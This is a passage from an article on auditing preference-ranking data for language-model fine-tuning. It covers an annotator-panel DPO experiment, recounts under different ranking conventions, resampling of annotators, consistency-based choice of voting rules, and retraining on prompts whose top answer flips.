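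They fine-tuned Llama models of three sizes with DPO, using a penalty weight of 0.1, which corresponds to β = 10 in the table above. One version used only the ratings from a single panel. Another used everyone's ratings but weighted each person by their chance of being on a panel. To test the models, they wrote 3,000 questions based on principles that a representative group of about 1,000 Americans had drawn up, and had GPT-5.2 rank the answers. For the largest model, with 8 billion parameters:

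| Training data | Pairs | Win rate against ordinary training on all ratings |
|---|---|---|
| One panel of 145 people | 5,737 | 61.8% |
| Everyone, weighted by chance of selection | 57,750 | 52.0% |

The two methods have the same training objective when averaged over all possible panels, so better representation alone does not explain why the panel did so much better. Sana and colleagues drew only one panel, which may have been a lucky choice. They also gave every model the same number of training steps, so the panel's model saw each pair about 20 times, while the others saw each pair twice. The order of the models stayed the same in a check with fewer steps. Even the weighted version's smaller gain may not come entirely from representation, because that version also gave each person's ratings a fixed total weight, while ordinary training gave more influence to people who rated more.

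Only 56 of the panel's 145 members took part from the United States, so it was also less American than its quotas suggest. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of annotators can change a model's behavior, but weaker evidence that sortition is the best way to choose them. Weighting the responses also cannot supply opinions that nobody collected. For example, *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) describes how a method that trains for the worst-served group works poorly if that group has few annotators.

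### An audit, starting with a recount

A developer can check which of these problems affect a dataset before paying for a full training run. The first four steps below need only the rankings, and a simple Borda count for each prompt is enough for most of them.

To begin the audit, the developer recounts the data under each completion convention, with unranked options getting no points, sharing the remaining points, or tying just below the last ranked option. The developer should also try leaving out pairs in which both options are unranked and, if there are enough full rankings, cutting those rankings to their top three options. For each version, the developer records how many prompts get a different top response and how many pairs are reversed.

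*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports a similar recount, in which labels from other AI judges replaced the original ones. The new labels kept the same winner in 91.7% of the pairs and reversed only 1.2%. The rest no longer had a clear winner, which is much less serious than a reversal.

If the conventions agree on nearly every prompt, the developer can use the simplest one. Otherwise, the developer should list the affected prompts for the later steps and add a question to the labeling form about why people stopped ranking.

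The next step is to compare people who ranked everything with people who stopped early, using the same prompts for both groups. In District 6, Vance was the first choice on 68% of the single-choice ballots but only 28% of the longer ones. If the developer finds a difference that large, it should keep the short rankings and fill them in only after asking a sample of the people who stopped early to rank the rest. If the two groups differ no more than two random groups of the same size would, it is reasonable either to delete the short rankings or to fill them in.

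### Resampling and splitting the annotators

To see how much the result depends on which annotators took part, the developer draws a new set at random from the existing annotators, allowing repeats, and recounts. Each person's labels have to stay together because they are not independent of one another. After perhaps 1,000 draws, the developer can calculate how often each prompt's top response changed.

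If 100 people compare two responses and 55 prefer A, A leads in only about 82% of the draws. With 1,000 people and the same split, it leads in 99.9%. Frequent changes in the top response are therefore a reason to recruit more annotators for those prompts, or to treat the leading responses as tied until more labels arrive. The rate of change can also be compared with the result of the first step. If resampling changes the top response on 20% of prompts and the choice of completion convention changes it on 3%, more annotators will probably help more than a better convention.

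Resampling assumes that everyone's labels belong in the data, so the developer should also repeat the count without the least consistent annotators. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that for 18.6% of prompts, removing these annotators reversed the majority's judgment of whether a response was harmful. If the developer's result is that sensitive, they should recheck the instructions and the repeated questions before training.

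A harsher test is to drop the few labels that matter most. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) does this for Bradley-Terry rankings by estimating which labels have the most influence, dropping them and fitting the scores again. Someone should read the dropped labels if so few of them decide the result.

The fourth step chooses a voting rule. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, propose a method called Aggregation by Consistency:

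1. Make a list of acceptable rules.
2. Split the annotators into two groups at random.
3. Apply each rule to both groups, and count the pairs of options that the two results put in opposite orders. A pair tied in either result counts as half.
4. Repeat with new splits, and choose the rule with the lowest average.

For partial rankings, the method gives less weight to options ranked mostly by people on one side of the split. If ten people ranked an option, it gets full weight when five are on each side, a weight of 0.23 when three are on one side and seven on the other, and no weight when all ten are on the same side.

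Berker and colleagues tested the method on simulated rankings with a known correct order. The rule that gave the most similar results for the two groups also came closest to that order. In 21 of 25 American elections held under IRV, at least one rule gave the same ranking for both halves of the voters in every split they tried, but that rule differed between elections. In some elections, IRV was the least consistent rule.

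The method also helps detect arbitrary lower rankings. Suppose people choose their favorite carefully and fill in the rest at random. Berker and colleagues prove that, with enough such rankings, the method will select plurality, which counts only first choices, from a list of rules that give points for each place. A developer who gets that result should stop training on the lower places.

A rule that always put the longest response first would be perfectly consistent, but its rankings could still be wrong. The list should therefore contain only rules that treat all responses alike, and the developer should write it before seeing any results. Gaining support can also lower a response's rank, because the new labels may lead the method to choose a different rule.

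With only three to five annotators per prompt, a single split gives very little information, so it makes more sense to average over all prompts and choose one rule for the whole dataset. If one rule is clearly more consistent than the one in use, the developer should switch. If several are equally consistent, the choice depends on whether the developer wants to favor majorities or broadly acceptable answers. If every rule is inconsistent, the developer needs to collect more labels.

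### Retraining on the cases that flip

By now the developer has a list of prompts whose top response changed in at least one step. The last step is to train two models, handling only those prompts differently, for example with a different convention for each model, and compare the models' answers. The comparison is necessary because the reward model may reduce the effect of a fault or spread it to prompts that had none.

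The developer can first run a check that takes less work than a full comparison. The developer trains two reward models, generates a batch of responses to each listed prompt and keeps the response that each model scores highest, as Shapira and colleagues did. If the two models' highest-scoring responses are similar even with large batches, a full comparison is less urgent.

The full comparison should use the β planned for the final model. Each version needs several training runs, because even runs on identical data differ somewhat. The comparison should measure accuracy, the size of the score gaps and which finished answers people prefer, and report those preferences separately for each group of annotators.

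*RLTHF* (2025) tested the effect of flipping the labels that a model flagged as wrong, which were 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. DPO on the datasets with flipped labels improved win rates more than DPO on the originals, so the flips corrected more errors than they introduced. In tests for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people agreed with 92% of the flips made jointly by two reward models, but with only 57% of those made by a single weaker one. Because automatic repairs vary in quality, a developer should have people check a sample of the flips before retraining.

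If the versions differ no more than repeated runs of the same version do, the fault does not noticeably affect the model's behavior, and the developer can keep the simpler treatment. If they differ on factual questions, an expert should settle the labels. If they differ on questions of taste or values, the data cannot show which version is right, so the developer has to choose whose preferences should count. In the meantime, the developer can lower β so that the model still gives other answers when one leads only narrowly.
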